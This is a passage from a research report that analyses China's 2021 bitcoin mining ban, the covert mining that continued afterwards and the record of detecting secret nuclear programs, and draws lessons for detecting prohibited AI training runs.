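| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China's share had been falling for well over a year before the first national order, so the ban sped up an existing shift. The zeros reported for July and August are doubtful, because the estimates rely on miners' internet addresses and some miners in China probably disguised theirs.

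### Moved machines and new ones

The recovery came partly from machines that left China and partly from new machines that foreign companies had ordered earlier. No public count separates the two. Compass Mining, a bitcoin mining company, credited much of the recovery to new equipment, most of it bought the year before. It noted that many Chinese owners had put their machines in storage or were still looking for somewhere to plug them in.

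The Block's *Bitcoin's hash rate has recovered by 50% since June crash* (2021) estimated from public orders that large North American miners were receiving at least 25,000 new machines a month. At about 100 trillion guesses per second each, typical of that generation, those machines would have added 2.5 exahashes per second every month. At that rate, they would account for only about an eighth of the rise in hash rate between early July and September 9, though the estimate leaves out private orders and deliveries to other regions.

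According to the same article, the Shenzhen company BIT Mining moved fewer than 10,000 of its more than 50,000 machines to Kazakhstan in two months. If every Chinese miner had moved and restarted a fifth of its capacity that quickly, the moved machines would account for about a third of the early recovery.

The American figures cover a longer period and give a rough upper limit on the share of growth that came from moved machines. According to the Cambridge Centre, US hashrate grew by about 2 exahashes per second each month in the first half of 2021. At that pace it would have gained about 15 between June and the following January, but it gained 45. About a third of the increase would therefore probably have happened without the ban. The other two-thirds includes both moved machines and new ones that Chinese miners would otherwise have bought. Moved machines probably supplied between a third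 and two-thirds of the growth outside China, and new machines most of the rest.

Trade records also suggest that new demand mattered. George and colleagues found that US imports of mining machines rose 58% relative to imports of similar products after the ban. The increase peaked several months later, so they concluded that American miners were expanding, not just absorbing unwanted Chinese stock. In *What Drives Crypto Mining?*, Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues (2026) found that most countries' surges in hardware imports had begun in 2020, driven mainly by cryptocurrency and hardware prices.

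China could have slowed both kinds of growth. Its three largest manufacturers made 95% of the world's bitcoin mining machines in early 2019, measured by computing power. The government closed the mines but did not stop exports of the machines.

### Shutting down, shipping and restarting

Once the power went off, owners had to sell their machines, store them or ship them abroad, but some lost them before they could. Alex Loh, a miner who later worked in Southeast Asia, said in The Star's *Bitcoin miners pivot to South-East Asia after China crackdown* (2024) that authorities seized about 3,000 of his machines in Inner Mongolia.

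Miners could sell their machines quickly, but only at much lower prices than before. Caixin reported in early July that machines for immediate delivery had lost 20–30% of their value since bitcoin traded at around $60,000. Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, had suspended spot sales in June because second-hand machines were flooding the market. According to Bitcoin Magazine, prices for newer models fell 48% over the summer, then rose 51% from their low by the end of September, which left them about a fifth below their starting level. The fall in bitcoin's price caused part of this loss.

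Shipping made more sense for newer machines. Bit Digital, a company based in New York with most of its equipment in China, published enough figures to follow its move:

- At the end of April 2021 it owned 43,606 machines, about 80% of them in China.
- Between April and June it sold about 11,000 that were too unprofitable or unsuited to the journey, according to The Block's *BIT Digital is migrating 14,500 bitcoin miners to the US*. About 9,500 were still in China on June 30.
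- By the end of September it had none left in China, although some were still in transit.
- By mid-November all of them had reached North America, as CoinDesk's *Bit Digital Migrates All Its Bitcoin Mining Out of China Amid Ban* (2021) reported.

Bit Digital began moving machines in October 2020, before the ban. The machines did not necessarily start running when they arrived, because the company said it took a while to secure electricity and prepare buildings. It mined 241 bitcoins in the last quarter of 2021, compared with 696 a year earlier, and blamed the drop mainly on the move, according to Cryptonewz (2022). At $50,000 per bitcoin, roughly the price in early September, the difference was worth about $23 million.

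Finding a site with power took longer than moving the machines. Compute North, an American company that houses other people's machines, had sold all its space for the second half of 2021, so its new Chinese customers, who wanted between 30 and 150 megawatts each, had to wait until 2022. Spare capacity in Russia and Central Asia filled up almost immediately. BIT Mining had an advantage because it had planned sites abroad before the crackdown. Three days after the State Council committee's statement, it announced a $9.3 million investment in a data center in Kazakhstan, and it had delivered its first 320 machines there by June 21.

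Idle time was probably one of the largest costs. At the end of September, a machine making 100 trillion guesses per second earned about $29 a day before electricity costs. At that rate, four months without power would have cost its owner about $3,500 in revenue. That could be more than half the price of a replacement, since Bit Digital agreed in October to pay at most $6,500 each for 10,000 new machines.

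The total number of machines that left China is uncertain. A Financial Times investigation, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia*, found that 14 large companies moved more than 2 million out of the country. That seems high, because that many machines running at Bit Digital's average speed would have had over 50% more hashrate than all of China had in May. Many of them were probably older and slower.

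Bitcoin mines are easier to relocate than AI data centers. Miners could restart within months partly because their machines work independently and need little more than electricity, cooling and an ordinary internet connection.

### Kazakhstan's shortage and the other host countries

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power, a border with China and a 2020 law that legalized mining. Trucks full of mining machines crossed the border, and mining companies already in the country received many calls from owners looking for space, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27 exahashes per second in October 2021.

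Kazakhstan's power grid couldn't keep up as national electricity consumption grew 8% in 2021, and repeated outages followed. The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan's Power Shortages* (2021) quotes the deputy energy minister as saying that only 50 mining companies had registered and the rest worked "in the shadows." The grid operator, KEGOC, blamed the shortage on more than 1,000 megawatts of mining demand and on breakdowns at power plants. bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city* cites local estimates that miners were using more than 1,500 megawatts by late 2021, with unregistered miners using two-thirds of it. The government asked Russia for extra electricity.

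Kazakh officials began by rationing power. A site in the south run by Xive, a Kazakh mining company, went without electricity for at least three weeks. In November 2021 the company gave up on the site and moved the machines, as McGregor (2021) reported in *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*. In January 2022, a week-long internet shutdown during political unrest stopped mining across the country. Later that month, KEGOC, the national grid operator, sent a memo to 196 power companies cutting off electricity to miners, CoinDesk (2022) reported. The government also raised taxes on mining and began closing unregistered sites, and in the spring it abruptly disconnected miners from the grid. Some owners who had left China in a hurry had to move again within a year.

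Russia was another disappointing refuge. It was the leading destination for the machines whose routes reporters could trace, according to Notebookcheck's summary of the Financial Times investigation. But the Cambridge Centre's estimate of Russian hashrate fell from 13.6 exahashes per second in August to 8.7 in January, while the country's central bank lobbied for a ban. Over the same period, US hashrate rose from 43 to 71, and Georgia, Texas and Kentucky accounted for more than half of the US total.

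Cheap electricity alone did not keep miners in a country. Darin Feinstein, a co-founder of the American mining company Core Scientific, said in an interview cited by Verdict that owners moving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of machines wanted political stability and protection for their property. Kazakhstan welcomed miners until mining threatened other customers' electricity, then changed course without needing pressure from a foreign government.

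### The effect on electricity and carbon emissions

George and colleagues measured how much of the ban's environmental benefit disappeared when mining moved. They compared electricity use in China's four main mining provinces with use in other provinces, before and after May 2021. Combined monthly consumption in the four provinces fell by 4,679 gigawatt-hours, or 0.59% of China's electricity use. Power plants burned less fossil fuel, which reduced China's carbon emissions by about 3.8 million metric tons a month, or 0.35%.

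Electricity consumption then rose in the United States, by a combined 2,078 gigawatt-hours a month in the five main mining states. Old coal plants supplied much of the extra power and ran for 1.8 more hours a day. In a model that combines both countries, the American increase offset 31% of China's reduction in electricity use and 37% of its reduction in fossil generation.

The true offset for electricity may be larger than 31%, because that figure relies on the combined model's estimate that consumption in China's mining provinces fell by about 6,800 gigawatt-hours a month. That is probably more than all Chinese bitcoin mining used, although miners of other currencies also used some power. A Cambridge estimate reported by The Wall Street Journal (2021) put bitcoin's worldwide consumption at about 130 terawatt-hours a year, and China's 46% share of that would be about 5,000 gigawatt-hours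 a month. Dividing the American increase by the smaller estimate of China's reduction, 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, gives an offset of 44%. Kazakhstan's additional 1,000 megawatts would have used another 730 gigawatt-hours a month while it lasted. Including Kazakhstan raises the range from 31–44% to roughly 42–60%, although George and colleagues found no significant change in electricity use in the other mining countries they studied.

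The new measurements make it less likely that the ban worsened bitcoin's carbon footprint. Earlier research cited by the Cambridge Centre had concluded that it did, because miners lost access to Chinese hydropower. But when the mines closed, Chinese coal plants reduced their output and hydropower dams did not, so even miners beside a dam had been causing other customers to use more coal power. Two very large dams opened in June 2021, which complicates the comparison, but fossil generation also fell in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, where hydropower capacity barely changed.

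China therefore achieved part of its goal of saving energy and cutting emissions, even though world hashrate recovered completely. Newer machines, which make more guesses with the same electricity, probably explain some of this difference. A government that wanted to prevent the computation anywhere in the world would only have delayed it by several months.

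## How bitcoin mining continued in secret in China

China's reported share of world mining stayed at zero for only two months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China was back in second place, with 22.3% of world hashrate, in September 2021, the month Beijing published its detailed national ban. Cambridge's monthly estimates end in January 2022. Later estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third, and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) still ranked it third in mid-2026.

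| Period | China's share | Exahashes per second | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 14.1% | 145 | Hashrate Index |
| First quarter 2026 | 11.7% | 125 | Philpot |
| Second quarter 2026 | 12.0% | 120 | Philpot |
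| Third quarter 2026 | 12.2% | 115 | Philpot |

The two series use different methods, so the fall in China's share between 2022 and 2025 may not be real. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* describes estimates based on pool data, machine sales and the spread of mining software. Another data firm, CryptoQuant, put China's share at 15–20% in late 2025. Secret mining now has more computing power than the legal industry it replaced. China had 145 exahashes per second in late 2025, compared with about 83 at the May 2021 peak, assuming its share was still 46%, as in April.

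### Why the reported zero was probably false

Most miners join a pool, a service that combines the guesses of many owners and divides the rewards according to the work each has done. Their machines stay in contact with the pool's server, so the pool's operator can see the internet address behind each connection. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few cooperating pools convert these addresses into totals for each country and send only those totals to Cambridge. Cambridge assumes that the rest of the world's miners are distributed in the same way.

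Miners can defeat this method with a proxy, a server elsewhere that passes on their messages under its own address. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9.2% of world hashrate, which Rauchs attributed to miners hiding their location. Similarly, one pool's data showed so much mining in the coastal Chinese province of Zhejiang that Cambridge reassigned it to other provinces.

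The sudden return in September is as hard to believe as the zero. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* points out that commercial mines depend on warehouse leases and power contracts, which owners could not have replaced in a month. It suggests that miners disguised their location while the crackdown looked serious and stopped hiding it when they felt safer. Cambridge gives much the same explanation and adds that miners had a financial reason to go back to a nearby server, because a distant proxy delays messages and a solution that arrives late may earn nothing.

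World hashrate provides a check, because analysts can measure it without knowing where any machine is. It fell by 96 exahashes per second between mid-May and early July, which was more than China's entire estimated capacity. Even allowing for noisy daily figures, most Chinese machines must really have stopped for a while.

Many were running again by August. Cambridge's figures imply that world hashrate averaged about 121 exahashes per second that month and 137 in September, a rise of 16, while China's reported hashrate rose from zero to 30. If China had really had none in August, the other countries' combined hashrate would have fallen by 14 while mining in the United States and Kazakhstan was growing. More likely, at least 14 exahashes per second, or 12% of the August total, was already running in China under foreign IP addresses.

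The September figure could be too high or too low. Cambridge's pools covered only about 38% of world hashrate, and most of them used to have their headquarters in China. If the other pools had no Chinese miners, China's true share was about 8.5%, or 12 exahashes per second. But about 5% of world hashrate still had Irish or German addresses in January 2022, and adding that much to September's share would give China 37 exahashes per second. The true figure was probably between 12 and 37, and Cambridge's estimate of 30 is reasonable but far from precise.

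### The electricity behind secret mining

Multiplying hashrate by the energy each guess uses gives the power the machines draw. The mix of old and new machines in use in 2021 probably needed 40 to 60 joules per trillion guesses. At 30 exahashes (30 million trillion guesses) per second, they would have drawn 1.2 to 1.8 gigawatts. The wider range of 12 to 37 exahashes per second gives 0.5 to 2.2 gigawatts.

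A typical machine drew about 3 kilowatts, so 1.2 to 1.8 gigawatts would have powered 400,000 to 600,000 of them. Cambridge says underground miners relied on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. If the average site drew 2 megawatts, there were 600 to 900 sites. Together they would have used less than 0.2% of China's electricity.

Provincial electricity records give some reason to doubt the higher estimates of how much mining continued. George and colleagues found that monthly consumption in the four main mining provinces fell by almost as much as all Chinese bitcoin mining had probably used. If a third of that mining had resumed in the same places, the fall should have been smaller. Some miners may have moved to other provinces or connected directly to small dams whose output the official figures did not include.

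Philpot says modern machines use 14–17 joules per trillion guesses, while older models use 25 or more. At 14 to 25 joules, the 115 exahashes per second estimated for the third quarter of 2026 would need 1.6 to 2.9 gigawatts. Five years after the ban, secret mining in China probably uses at least as much power as it did in September 2021.

### Enforcement without prison terms for mining

China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) reports that the September 2021 notice cut off miners' power, forbade new mines, ended miners' loans and tax support, and planned higher electricity prices for existing mines until they closed. The notice singled out small hydropower firms as suppliers and prohibited passing off a new mine as a data center. Xinhua reported that Beijing would count the ban on new projects when it assessed local governments' energy savings,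 which gave them a reason to enforce it.

In May, Inner Mongolia opened a telephone line for tips about mines. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* promised better technology for tracking both mining and trading, and told provinces to combine online monitoring with in-person inspections. In November, the national planning agency said it would focus on industrial-scale mines and state-owned organizations, and would consider punitive tariffs for people mining on cheap household electricity, according to China Daily.

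In late September 2021, a moderate increase in electricity prices would not have stopped anyone with modern equipment. A machine that used 72 kilowatt-hours a day earned $29, so its owner could pay up to 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the usual Chinese price, before losing money. By mid-2026, mining income had fallen so far that the same machine would break even at about 4 cents, and a price increase would hurt much more.

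The harshest punishment went to an official, Xiao Yi. BNN Bloomberg reported in November 2021 that China had expelled Xiao, a former provincial official in Jiangxi, for supporting mining companies against government policy and taking bribes. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison. His case would have been a warning to other officials against openly sponsoring a mine, but he was convicted of bribery and abuse of power rather than of mining itself.

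The ban remained almost entirely administrative for miners themselves, and the notice ranks below a law or formal regulation. Civil courts have since refused to enforce mining contracts, so a miner whose partner keeps the machines has little recourse. Prosecutors could still charge people for related crimes such as stealing electricity or laundering money. But the manufacturer Canaan told Reuters in 2025 that making and selling mining machines had stayed legal, so a secret miner could buy equipment from an ordinary company.

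Mining in secret was often worth the risk. A machine bought at Bit Digital's top price of $6,500, earning $29 a day before electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, would pay for itself in about eight and a half months. An owner who expected inspectors to seize it after a year could still make a profit, provided mining income didn't fall. A realistic chance of even a short prison sentence would have made the risk not worth taking for many owners. The Chinese case shows that much activity can survive a ban that mainly threatens equipment and income.

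### Why local governments and power sellers allowed it

Some Chinese power stations produce electricity that they cannot deliver to distant customers. In Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a Xinjiang miner who gave only the surname Wang said that a lot of the province's energy could not be sent elsewhere, "so you consume it in the form of crypto mining." For such a plant, selling the power at almost any price above its running costs is better than wasting it, but the ban required plants to turn miners away even when they had no other buyer.

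Wang started mining in late 2024 and said that new projects were under construction. A source at a machine manufacturer told Reuters that mining had also revived because some local governments short of cash had built too many data centers and had computing sites and electricity to spare. Bitcoin's price was also rising, and it reached a record in October 2025. Miners responded quickly. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, and a source told Reuters that the share passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025. Canaan attributed the rise partly to American tariffs that disrupted its US sales.

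Political connections probably protected some sites. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) describes a system of favoritism for operators close to the Communist Party. Beijing also had limited reason to pursue every mine. Its stated aims were to save energy and prevent financial risk, and a few hundred small sites using surplus power did little to undermine either aim.

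That tolerance had limits. In December 2025, many miners in Xinjiang shut down after the authorities began investigating operators who had promoted their mines on social media, according to Harper's sources. Jack Kong, who runs the chip company Nano Labs, estimated that at least 400,000 machines had stopped and that world hashrate had fallen by 100 exahashes per second in a day. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because 400,000 machines of the kind Harper assumed, each making roughly 100 trillion guesses per second, would account for only about 40 exahashes per second.

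TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) compared the hashrate that individual pools reported. Hashrate fell most at two pools serving mainly North America, where cold weather had led miners to cut their power use. Within days the loss had shrunk to about 20 exahashes per second, nearly all of it at one pool, SpiderPool. The article suggests that some Xinjiang miners may have switched off during the inspections and quietly restarted afterwards.

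Later estimates support the smaller figure. Philpot estimates that China's hashrate fell from 145 to 125 exahashes per second after the shutdowns. By the third quarter of 2026, China had lost 21% of its late-2025 hashrate, while the world had lost about 9% because mining had become less profitable. If Chinese mining would otherwise have shrunk at the world rate, enforcement removed only about an eighth of it, although the government had known about underground mining for four years.

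### Illegal mining in Malaysia, Iran and Venezuela

Power companies can detect miners who steal electricity more easily than police can. A meter on a neighborhood transformer records how much power enters the area, and customers' own meters record how much they pay for. If the gap is much larger than the normal losses in the wires, someone has probably bypassed a meter.

Malaysia has used this method extensively. Mining is legal there, but stealing electricity is a crime. In November 2025, the energy ministry reported that the national power company, Tenaga Nasional, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020 to 13,827 sites that mined with stolen power. The average loss per site was about 330,000 ringgit, enough to run 25 machines for a year at half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour. Investigators can evidently find very small operations, but they have not stopped new ones from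 appearing. The method also does not expose miners who pay for their electricity, as many in China do.

Iran licensed some miners and tried to stop the rest from using its heavily subsidized electricity. It banned mining for four months starting in May 2021 and again that December, according to CryptoRank. Cambridge's estimate of Iran's mining then fell from 3.75 exahashes per second in August 2021 to 0.23 in January 2022. As in China, the drop probably came at least partly from miners changing what they disclosed. In 2024 the state power company said it had found more than 200,000 unlicensed machines and offered the public about $20 for each one reported. At 3 kilowatts each, 200,000 machines would draw 600 megawatts. Luxor still estimated Iran's mining at about 8 exahashes per second in late 2025. Philpot reports that the number fell to about 2 after American and Israeli strikes in February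 2026 disrupted the power grid.

Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 exahashes per second that quarter. Philpot cites a specialist on the country who believes that the state runs most of the machines, using power that the grid cannot deliver elsewhere. The police pursue private miners who draw on household electricity. Such a ban puts no pressure on a state program, because the state both runs the program and enforces the ban.

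### How AI training differs from mining

Large training runs are easier to suppress than bitcoin mining because they need many chips working together. A single mining machine can earn money within a day. An owner can put ten beside a small dam, switch them off when an inspector comes and lose only the income from those hours. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s working together for 100 days. If those chips were spread over hundreds of small sites, as Chinese miners spread their machines, they would have to exchange corrections to the model over much slower connections.

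Interruptions also cost AI developers more than they cost miners. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that miners can power down in an instant, "something the AI capacity replacing them can't yet do." A developer could save a run's progress and resume later, so an inspection wouldn't necessarily destroy the work. But if a $900 million cluster loses its value evenly over five years, every idle month costs $15 million.

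Miners can pay for new machines out of current income, and their bitcoins are worth as much as anyone else's. A secret AI developer has to pay for chips, staff and electricity before it has a model, and it cannot then sell the model openly without inviting questions about how it was trained. It could still use the model privately, for example to trade in financial markets or do research, but it could not reach the customers who pay for most frontier models. This should deter companies more than governments, which may want a model for military use.

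Other differences would help someone training AI illegally. Bitcoin machines can do almost nothing except mine, so an inspector who finds a warehouse full of them has found the violation. AI chips also run lawful scientific work and existing models, so an inspector would need records or technical tests to show that they had trained a forbidden model. A surplus data center that once hosted miners could hold AI chips under an ordinary lease, and the local government would have the same reason to welcome the rent.

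Miners also have to stay connected to other computers to get paid, and the public ledger shows their total activity. This let analysts tell that Chinese machines had stopped in June 2021 and that the zero reported for August was wrong. An AI training run can work without any outside connection once its data is on site. No public measure would show how much secret training remained after a ban, so a government might wrongly conclude from the lack of evidence that the ban had worked.

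Timing matters even more, because closing a data center may achieve little once someone has copied the finished model, whereas closing a mine after two years still prevents everything it would have mined afterwards. A success rate that would be excellent against miners could therefore be inadequate against AI training. If five groups each attempt a run and the authorities have a 90% chance of stopping each one in time, there is still a 41% chance that at least one group succeeds.

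A government that feared a catastrophe would presumably try harder than China did against mining, and it would have far fewer sites to find. How much this would help depends on the compute threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP draws no more power than a modest bitcoin mine, and the electricity used by China's secret miners in September 2021 could have powered several hundred such runs at once. China's experience gives little reason to think officials would notice one from its power use alone. A single 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP, by contrast, would draw between a sixth and a third of the power used by all those miners together.

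## How secret nuclear programs were found or missed

Governments have used spies, satellites and international inspectors to search for secret nuclear weapons programs. They searched much harder than China did for bitcoin mines, since China had little reason to find every one. Their record of finding these programs is the closest precedent for finding a state that secretly trains a forbidden AI model or shelters a company that does. Foreign governments often suspected a program within a few years but usually took longer to confirm it, and several countries continued their programs after they were exposed.

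### Two routes to a bomb

Making the explosive material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). One way is to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to the roughly 90% typically used in weapons. Modern plants turn uranium into a gas and spin it at high speed in cylinders called centrifuges, which gradually separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. The other way is to run a nuclear reactor, where some of the uranium fuel turns into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

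A plutonium reactor is far easier to find than a centrifuge plant. According to the US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a reactor that makes enough plutonium for about ten weapons a year gives off 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. Infrared sensors on satellites would detect that heat. A centrifuge plant with the same output needs about 10,000 machines and 10,000 square meters of floor but draws only about 300 kilowatts, as much as many large commercial buildings do.

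The electricity figure follows from the council's assumptions. Ten weapons take about 250 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and each kilogram takes 200 units of separation work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. At 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, the plant uses 2.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 285 kilowatts around the clock.

An enrichment plant that supplies one bomb a year could be much smaller. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security specialist at MIT, estimated that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build one in a space the size of a school cafeteria and run it on one diesel generator. He put the cost at perhaps as little as $20 million (quoted in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*).

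### Safeguards before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting of nuclear material, together called safeguards, to check that countries do not use civilian nuclear programs to make weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, almost every country without nuclear weapons agreed to declare its nuclear material and let the agency verify the declaration. Inspectors measured the material, sealed containers and installed cameras. They were not set up to look for facilities that a country should have declared but had not.

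Iraq exploited this gap in the 1980s at Tuwaitha, its main research center. Inspectors visited regularly and accounted for the declared reactor fuel, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the site. The agency learned how large the secret program was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

In 1992 the IAEA adopted a rule, called modified Code 3.1, that requires countries to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that the original rule normally required design information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a country could legally build most of a plant without telling anyone. The agency also began wiping surfaces to collect microscopic traces of uranium and plutonium, and made more use of tips from national intelligence agencies.

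The largest reform was the voluntary Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit a wider range of places, typically with 24 hours' notice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known case of a country building or running a secret enrichment plant, reactor or reprocessing plant while under the protocol. But Baker warned that almost no country is known to have pursued weapons while under it, so its clean record might mean that it deters cheating or just that few countries wanted to cheat. The checks are also slow. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished assessing whether 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol had undeclared nuclear activities.

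### Seven cases

The table lists the best-known secret projects since the 1970s in order of starting date. Several dates are approximate, especially for North Korea.

| Project | Start | First foreign suspicion | Exposure | What gave it away | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, weapons | 1974 | Mid-1970s | 1977 | Satellite images of a test site | It built six bombs, then dismantled them |
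| Iraq, enrichment | 1982 | Late 1970s, about its reactors | 1991 | A defector and inspectors' photographs | Inspectors dismantled the program |
| Iran, centrifuges and the Natanz plant | 1985 (plant about 2001) | By 1995 | August 2002 | An opposition group | Inspections, sanctions, a 2015 deal and bombing in 2025 |
| Libya, centrifuges | 1997 | About 2000 | December 2003 | Spying on its suppliers and a seized shipment | Libya surrendered its equipment |
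| North Korea, enrichment | About 1997 | About 1999 | October 2002 (plant shown in November 2010) | Purchases, then a tour for visitors | It expanded enrichment |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | About 2005 | September 2007 | Satellite images and photographs from inside | Israel bombed it |
| Iran, Fordow plant | About 2006 | About 2007 | September 2009 | Western intelligence | Sanctions, a 2015 deal and bombing in 2025 |

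People with inside knowledge exposed some of the most important sites. In 1991 an Iraqi defector described an enrichment method that Western analysts had considered obsolete, and inspectors then photographed the equipment as Iraqi trucks carried it away. An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz site, although the National Research Council notes that evidence of a secret centrifuge program was emerging publicly as early as 1995. In Syria, satellites showed a large building in the desert, but its outer shell hid its purpose. Photographs taken inside, which American officials published in 2008, showed a reactor much like North Korea's.

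British and American intelligence agencies uncovered Libya's nuclear program through its suppliers. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to several countries, and the agencies had penetrated his network by about 2000. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched. Talks with Libya had begun earlier that year, and two months after the search it announced that it would give up the program. North Korea also bought from Khan, and its purchases helped persuade the United States that it was working on uranium enrichment.

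Satellites worked best against conspicuous construction. The Soviet Union spotted South Africa's test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977 and told the United States. American agencies noticed North Korea's plutonium reactor early in its construction in the 1980s, according to the council, and steam from its cooling tower confirmed in 1986 that it was running. The agencies had less success detecting uranium enrichment at the same complex. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern plant that they said contained 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea had installed it in an existing building at one of the most closely watched places in the world, and no foreign government had publicly identified it.

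Sampling mostly confirmed what people already suspected, because inspectors had to know where to collect the samples. In 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, and in 2008 they found processed uranium at the bombed site in Syria.

### Detection delay and yearly detection rate

The detection delay is the time from the start of a hidden project until an outside government or inspector discovers it. Discovery is often gradual, so the delay depends on which date is chosen. If discovery is dated to the year when outsiders had enough evidence to expose or confront the country, the seven delays are 3 years for South Africa, 9 for Iraq, 17 for Iran's centrifuge program, 6 for Libya, 5 for North Korea, 6 for Syria and 3 for Fordow. The average is 7 years and the median is 6.

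These delays also give a detection rate, the chance per year that someone finds a project that is still hidden. If the chance is the same for every project and every year, then

discoveries per year = projects found ÷ total years hidden

chance of discovery in one year = 1 − e^(−discoveries per year)

The seven projects stayed hidden for a total of 49 years, so the estimated rate is one discovery per seven years of hiding, or a 13% chance each year. At that rate, a project has a 35% chance of discovery within three years and a 63% chance within seven. With only seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly chance runs from about 6% to 25%, even if the dates are right and the cases are typical.

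Other reasonable choices change the answer considerably.

| Cases and counting rule | Projects found | Years hidden | Years per discovery | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, until exposure | 7 | 49 | 7.0 | 13% |
| All seven, until first suspicion | 7 | 20 | 2.9 | 30% |
| Five main sites, from the start of construction | 4 | 15 | 3.8 | 23% |
| Leaving out Iran's 17-year centrifuge program | 6 | 32 | 5.3 | 17% |
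| Counting Iraq as not found | 6 | 49 | 8.2 | 12% |
| Adding six early discoveries, after two years each | 13 | 61 | 4.7 | 19% |
| Adding two unknown programs, hidden for 20 years each | 7 | 89 | 12.7 | 8% |

The row for main sites measures time from the start of construction. It covers Natanz, Fordow, the Syrian reactor, Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya (begun around 1987) and the North Korean plant that Hecker saw. The North Korean plant counts as a year of successful hiding because the North Koreans revealed it themselves. Big sites seem easier to find than the years of laboratory work and purchasing that come before them.

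Iraq's program would probably have stayed hidden for longer if the country had not lost a war and then faced intrusive inspections. Because those circumstances were unusual, one row counts the program's nine years of secrecy but not its discovery. This barely changes the rate, whereas the choice between counting suspicion and counting exposure changes it by more than a factor of two.

Inspectors acting alone did much worse. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria were all under safeguards, yet their five projects ran for a total of 41 years and the IAEA was not the first to find any of them. If the agency had had more than about a 7% chance of discovering each project in a given year, it would have been unlikely to go that long without finding one first. Baker similarly concluded that the older safeguards repeatedly missed secret sites because their designers had focused on declared ones.

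### Programs missing from the list

A list of exposed programs leaves out any that stayed secret. Nobody can rule out two such programs lasting 20 years each, and they would lower the estimated rate from 13% to 8%. Baker gives two reasons to think few such programs exist. States that want weapons for deterrence or prestige usually announce them, and of the ten countries widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. New leaders also tend to reveal their predecessors' secrets, as happened to varying degrees in Brazil, South Africa and Yugoslavia.

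Those reasons apply less to programs that stopped before producing a weapon. A country might enrich a little uranium, lose interest and never disclose it. When South Korea began applying the Additional Protocol in 2004, it disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. Baker describes this as small-scale research, not part of a weapons program, but the case shows that some work comes to light only because the government reports it.

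Famous cases also leave out many programs that were detected early. The National Research Council lists Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Sweden as countries that began working toward a weapon and stopped. In each case, it says, the United States had early indications and could put diplomatic pressure on the country's leaders. If we guess that outsiders found all six programs after two years, the rate rises to 19%.

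Some governments never started a secret program because they expected to be caught. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how states adapt to the risk of detection, for instance by building a legal civilian program that they could later turn toward weapons. The governments that did hide programs presumably thought they had a better than average chance of avoiding detection, so the historical detection rate might be too low for a typical country.

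These effects work in opposite directions, and their net size can't be calculated. A range of 8% to 25% a year seems reasonable for confirmed discovery of a state program. The 13% figure is imprecise because it is based on seven cases with uncertain dates.

### When suspicion was wrong

The highest rate, 30%, is in the row where first suspicion counts as discovery. That rate doesn't account for false alarms, and a government that suspects every unfriendly country will eventually be right about some of them.

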